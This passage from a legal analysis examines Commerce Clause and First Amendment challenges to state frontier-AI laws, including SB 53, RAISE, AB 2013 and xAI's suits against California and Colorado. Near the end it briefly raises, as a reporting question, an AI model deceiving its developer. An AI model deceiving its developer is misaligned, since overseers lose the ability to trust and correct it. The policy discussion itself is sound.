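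The best challenger would be a developer with no office, staff or customers in the state. One example could be a company whose model reaches New York only through another business's product, the situation that worries Perault and Ramaswamy. A court could rule for that company without striking down the whole law. The Minnesota judgment was limited in this way, and a similar judgment against SB 53 could leave the law in force for companies that are based in California or do business there.

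### Complying in one state at a time

Courts have faced a similar problem with the internet. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial court struck down a New York law on adult material online. Publishers could not tell which visitors were New Yorkers, so to obey the law they would have had to change their websites for everyone.

*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, argues that this reasoning is out of date. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to verify visitors' ages and acknowledged how much the internet had changed since its early cases. According to the essay, companies can now use location data and identity checks to follow different rules in different states, and AI companies already adapt their products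 to local privacy and consumer laws.

*Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it did not overrule *Pataki* on the Commerce Clause. The essay is also about AI services rather than training. A company can use location data to turn off a chatbot feature in New York, but to give New Yorkers a differently trained model, it would have to train a separate one. It has even less control over a model that anyone can download. Frazier has the better argument if a state dictates how companies train their models.

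SB 53 and RAISE do not regulate beyond their states' borders. A developer can send an incident report to New York without filing one anywhere else. It cannot confine its framework to one state the way a pork producer can set aside a herd for California, but it can train the same model for everyone and comply with both laws.

### How far Bullock has gone

Bullock's two commentaries on the executive order do not discuss extraterritoriality as a separate objection. But in November 2025 he wrote that the leading state frontier laws "would likely survive any dormant commerce clause challenges brought against them", a prediction broad enough to include it. His July 2026 remark about limits on New York's rulemaking may touch on the subject, but it is too vague to show his view.

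Bullock reads the pork case to mean that a state law generally violates the dormant Commerce Clause only when the state is purposely discriminating. One can infer, though he has not written this, that a law that treats everyone alike should survive even if it affects companies elsewhere. The Minnesota decision shows that this is too simple, because the Eighth Circuit struck down a law without finding discrimination. That decision came five months before Bullock published his first commentary, but his discussion of the Commerce Clause there does not mention it. His word "generally" leaves room for such exceptions, and his prediction about SB 53 and RAISE still looks right, because neither law controls transactions between parties outside the state the way Minnesota's did.

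The prediction also covers only the dormant Commerce Clause. A state could win under that clause and still lose if another part of the Constitution limits the territorial reach of its laws. The Task Force may use either theory, though Bullock wrote that he would be "somewhat surprised" if it found a decisive argument for broad preemption that everyone else had missed.

### Frazier's obstruction doctrine

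Frazier (2026), in *The Obstruction Doctrine*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, tries to supply such an argument. He acknowledges that the pork case has made the dormant Commerce Clause a doubtful route for challengers. He proposes that courts instead strike down a state law if it does any of the following:

- closes off access to a national market
- breaks up a subject that needs one national rule
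- hinders an established federal effort, such as the building of interstate highways

He draws these tests from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Washington State had refused to let Buck run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because officials thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court ruled for Buck. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the state's main purpose was to prevent competition, not to make the highway safe or preserve it. He added that the state had made a judgment that belonged to the federal government and had defeated the purpose of federal spending on interstate roads.

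Frazier himself raises the main objection, that *Buck* is a dormant Commerce Clause case. If the pork decision narrowed that clause, relying on the old cases under a new name may not work. He replies that the Court questioned only whether judges can weigh moral interests against economic ones, and left intact the principles of market access and national uniformity. He also thinks other parts of the Constitution support his doctrine, including the Privileges and Immunities Clause, which protects citizens of one state from discrimination by another.

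His reply is only partly convincing. Most of the cases he relies on are also Commerce Clause cases, and the pork producers did argue that their industry needed one national rule. Gorsuch told them to take that argument to Congress. He was not writing for a majority there, but the passage is a bad sign for a doctrine that would have judges decide which subjects need national uniformity. Frazier admits that each of his tests rests on "a handful of cases" and needs much more support.

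The doctrine also fits RAISE poorly. Frazier says the act fails the uniformity test because a developer cannot train models that satisfy New York, California and other states at the same time. But the duties he lists are publishing safety protocols, dealing with a new state office and reporting incidents within 72 hours. A developer can do all of these without changing how it trains a model. His argument would be stronger against California's SB 1047, which he also discusses. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

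## The claim that disclosure laws compel speech

A state law can satisfy the dormant Commerce Clause and still violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. Most of what SB 53 and RAISE require of companies is writing, so both laws are open to this objection. xAI has raised it against AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, and a federal appeals court heard the case in November 2026.

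### What Bullock and his colleagues have said

Bullock's December 2025 commentary contains no First Amendment argument. The closest passage considers what the Task Force might try beyond the theories named in the executive order, since the order also let it challenge laws that were "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. Bullock admitted that nobody could be sure what the Justice Department's lawyers would argue. But he wrote that after months of discussion, the best theories anyone had proposed for preempting state laws by executive action were the dormant Commerce Clause and the FCC's supposed power under the Communications Act. He thought both were weak, and called this "a bearish indicator" for the Task Force.

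LawAI's main analysis of compelled speech is *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), by Bahrad Sokhansanj and Mackenzie Arnold. Bullock is not an author, so the paper is not evidence of his views. His colleagues are less confident that state laws will survive speech challenges than he is that they will survive commerce challenges. They write that transparency laws "are not doomed", but that legislators can no longer assume courts will review a law leniently just because it requires companies to disclose facts.

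### Three standards

A speech case often depends on which test the judge applies. There are three candidates:

| Standard | Speech it covers | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the government dictates | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |
| Central Hudson test | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
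| Zauderer review | Required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law survives |

A state therefore wants to show first that a disclosure is commercial speech and then that it qualifies for Zauderer review, but both steps have become harder.

The Supreme Court treats speech as commercial when it relates to a proposed sale or other deal, as an advertisement does. Courts disagree about what other speech counts as commercial. A safety report that customers don't read before buying is hard to classify.

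They also disagree about Zauderer, a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court applied a lenient test and allowed Ohio to require the missing information. Many courts have since used that test for disclosures unrelated to misleading advertising, including cigarette warnings and labels showing where meat comes from. Some judges and companies want to limit the test to cases of deception. Sokhansanj and Arnold call this a minority position, but if courts adopted it, states would lose their best defense of many disclosure laws.

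### How courts narrowed the lenient test

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or cheap services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The majority added that it was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long accepted.

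Companies have since argued that many kinds of disclosures are controversial. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to two California laws and blocked their reporting requirements.

The first law required social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories the state had chosen. The judges suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its terms of service and existing moderation policies. They objected to making companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" such as racism and misinformation.

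The second law required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children and what they were doing about those risks. The court objected that businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk of children seeing harmful content. It applied the First Amendment even though the companies would have given these reports to the state in confidence.

Scientific disputes can also make required warnings vulnerable in court. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, even though people disagreed about the danger of the radiation. But according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts later struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disputed the risk.

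Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be separating disclosures that explain how a product works from those that make a company say its product is harmful, though they don't claim this is a formal rule. The distinction fits most of the cases, though not the phone case, and it is worrying for a law about catastrophic risk.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected it. Unlike SB 53, the law applies to companies of any size.

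xAI sued on December 29, 2025. Besides the speech claim, it argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* recounts. The speech claim matters most for SB 53, because a ruling on the other two would depend more on the details of AB 2013.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people information for choosing between models. xAI had argued that California's real aim was to expose biased data and influence what xAI's chatbot, Grok, says. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, not from the statute or any legislator. He wrote that there was "nothing political" about a consumer wanting to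 know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical or scientific data.

But Bernal applied Central Hudson instead of the more lenient Zauderer test, because the Supreme Court has made little use of Zauderer outside misleading advertising. He did so even though he said he might be inclined to find the summaries purely factual and uncontroversial. He doubted xAI's claim that the information would be useless to consumers, but thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of limited use or that California had demanded more than it needed.

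The title of the Volokh Conspiracy post *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, which reprints long passages from the order, goes further than Bernal's ruling. A company asking for a preliminary injunction has to show that it will probably win. Bernal held that xAI had not shown this, but he also wrote that it had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits under Central Hudson", so California could still lose the case.

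xAI appealed. Its brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company wants strict scrutiny, on the ground that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok and is discriminating against its viewpoint. It adds that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

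California answers that the summaries are factual product disclosures, which help people compare systems and judge where a model's biases or limitations might come from. It also says xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to reveal. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports the state, even though it exists to defend free speech. It argues in its brief, described on the page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that the large developers control information about how their systems work, and that courts should be more lenient toward laws that give the public accurate facts about commercial products.

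The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in force, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal is over.

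This decision could affect SB 53 far more than any ruling so far. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could endanger SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group supporting California, expected the courts to favor the state. But Transformer noted that even the Central Hudson test would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits, which could delay new laws. California could therefore win and still find SB 53 harder to defend if the Ninth Circuit adopts Bernal's reasoning.

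The court could also rule narrowly, because the appeal is only about temporary relief and xAI is challenging the law only as it applies to itself. The judges could agree that the company has not yet proved enough and leave the choice between Central Hudson and Zauderer for later.

### The Colorado suit

xAI opened a second case on April 9, 2026, against Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination. The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending, and to disclose information about those systems.

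xAI argued that Colorado's AI Act would make it redesign Grok to favor the state's positions on contested subjects, and that the act separately compelled it to describe how it reduces bias, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. NetChoice, a technology trade association, supported the first argument. It says that every stage of AI development involves "subjective, protected editorial judgments", much like those of a publisher choosing what to print. That argument is strongest when a state tries to change a model's output, which SB 53 does not do.

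xAI also used both of the Commerce Clause theories that critics have raised against frontier laws. It said that the act reached any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and that the possible need to retrain models nationwide was a clearly excessive burden under Pike, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The claim about territory did not rely on the Commerce Clause alone. Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* notes that xAI also invoked the "horizontal separation of powers", meaning the constitutional limits on one state's authority over another's affairs.

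The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. This was its first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) based its own claim on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts discrimination by states. It objected that Colorado made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The department announced this claim even though the executive order had put the Commerce Clause first among the Task Force's arguments and xAI had already made that argument in the suit.

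No court has ruled on any of these claims. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado jointly asked for a pause because legislators might change the act, and that on April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on an injunction. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. The new act mainly requires transparency and record-keeping and gives consumers rights when automated tools influence important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it.

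EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the new act may make some or all of the claims moot because it removes many of the provisions xAI challenged. The case was still technically active in June, according to LawFuel, and xAI was due to ask for an injunction once the state finished writing its rules. A compelled speech claim might survive, since the new act still requires disclosures.

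### Bullock's forecast a year later

Bullock predicted that the Task Force probably would not find a decisive new argument for eliminating state AI laws in general, and so far he has been right. The equal protection theory is new to this dispute, but no court has accepted it, and it would not work against SB 53 or RAISE because they do not regulate discrimination.

Colorado's repeal doesn't refute him either, because the act already had powerful critics in the state, including Polis. Bullock called it "a pretty bad law", though he rejected the claim that it would force models to produce false results. In a passage about the FTC's powers, he pointed out that the act prohibited only *unlawful* discrimination.

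Bullock's list of the best available theories looks weaker because it left out the First Amendment, even though the executive order had told the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel disclosures. He might answer that he was listing ways for the executive branch to preempt state laws, and that a company usually brings its own free speech claim. But the order's words "otherwise unlawful" were broad enough to cover free speech claims, and the government can support a suit that a company brings.

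The Justice Department also backed xAI in Minnesota, where the company argues that a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people violates the First Amendment, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4, a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. The judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and the company has appealed.

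No company had sued claiming federal preemption, which Bullock had also seen as a bad sign for the Task Force. xAI sued over AB 2013 later that month, but on other grounds.

### SB 53 duty by duty

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, tie disclosures to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. They mention SB 53 only briefly, and no court has considered a speech challenge to it, so any ranking of its duties relies on inference from cases about other laws.

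**A requirement to publish a safety framework** is fairly safe from a compelled-speech challenge when a company already has one. The Ninth Circuit suggested that a state may require a company to disclose existing policies, and most frontier developers already publish such policies. SB 53 goes further by requiring every large developer to have a framework that addresses ten listed topics. A developer that considers catastrophic risk a fantasy would still have to explain how it manages that risk. California could reply that the company chooses its own thresholds and mitigations, and that the topics concern the company's own product rather than other people's opinions.

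Of the disclosure requirements, the one most vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge is that large developers publish risk summaries with a new model. A statement that a model might help someone build a biological weapon is a judgment about an uncertain future, and the state defines catastrophic risk. The requirement resembles the child-risk reporting requirement that the Ninth Circuit blocked. A challenger could also cite the cancer-warning cases, since experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

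California would have good answers to the claim that its law compels speech. Unlike a cancer warning requirement, the law does not dictate a conclusion, so a developer that finds little risk can say so. Which tests a company ran and what results it got are also matters of fact. Mass death is a much less political subject than hate speech or misinformation, even if people argue about how likely AI is to cause it.

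California may have more trouble showing that the summaries are commercial speech at all. Bernal accepted AB 2013's summaries because they help customers choose a model. But someone choosing a chatbot to draft emails has little reason to compare models by how likely they are to help a terrorist. California could point to businesses that build products on these models and want to know about their dangers. If that argument failed, the state would face strict scrutiny and might well lose.

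California would have a reasonable chance of winning under Central Hudson. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a substantial interest. The parties would dispute whether the state needs companies to *publish* the summaries, since SB 53 already has a confidential channel for reporting the risks of internal use. California would have to explain what publication adds, such as letting outside researchers find mistakes that a small state office would miss.

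**Private reports to the state**

Incident reports are much safer because they mostly state what happened and when. They still require some judgment, such as whether a model's deception of its developer shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The confidential summaries of risks from internal use are more vulnerable because they call for opinions about danger and may concern models that nobody can buy. Confidentiality alone won't protect them, since the child-risk reports were confidential too. But a judge may see a private report to a regulator as less burdensome than a public statement in the company's own name.

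The rule against false statements restricts speech instead of compelling it, so *Zauderer* does not apply. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a company that lies to customers about its safety tests would have a weak defense. But a chief executive's essay about the future of AI may not be commercial speech, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should prevent most lawsuits over such essays.

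A judge who rejected the public risk summaries could leave incident reporting in place. The result might also differ in New York, where the federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, does not have to follow the Ninth. In 2009, the Second Circuit used Zauderer to uphold New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, even though the rule was not meant to correct misleading advertising. RAISE may therefore be more likely than SB 53 to get the lenient test, even though the two laws require nearly the same disclosures.
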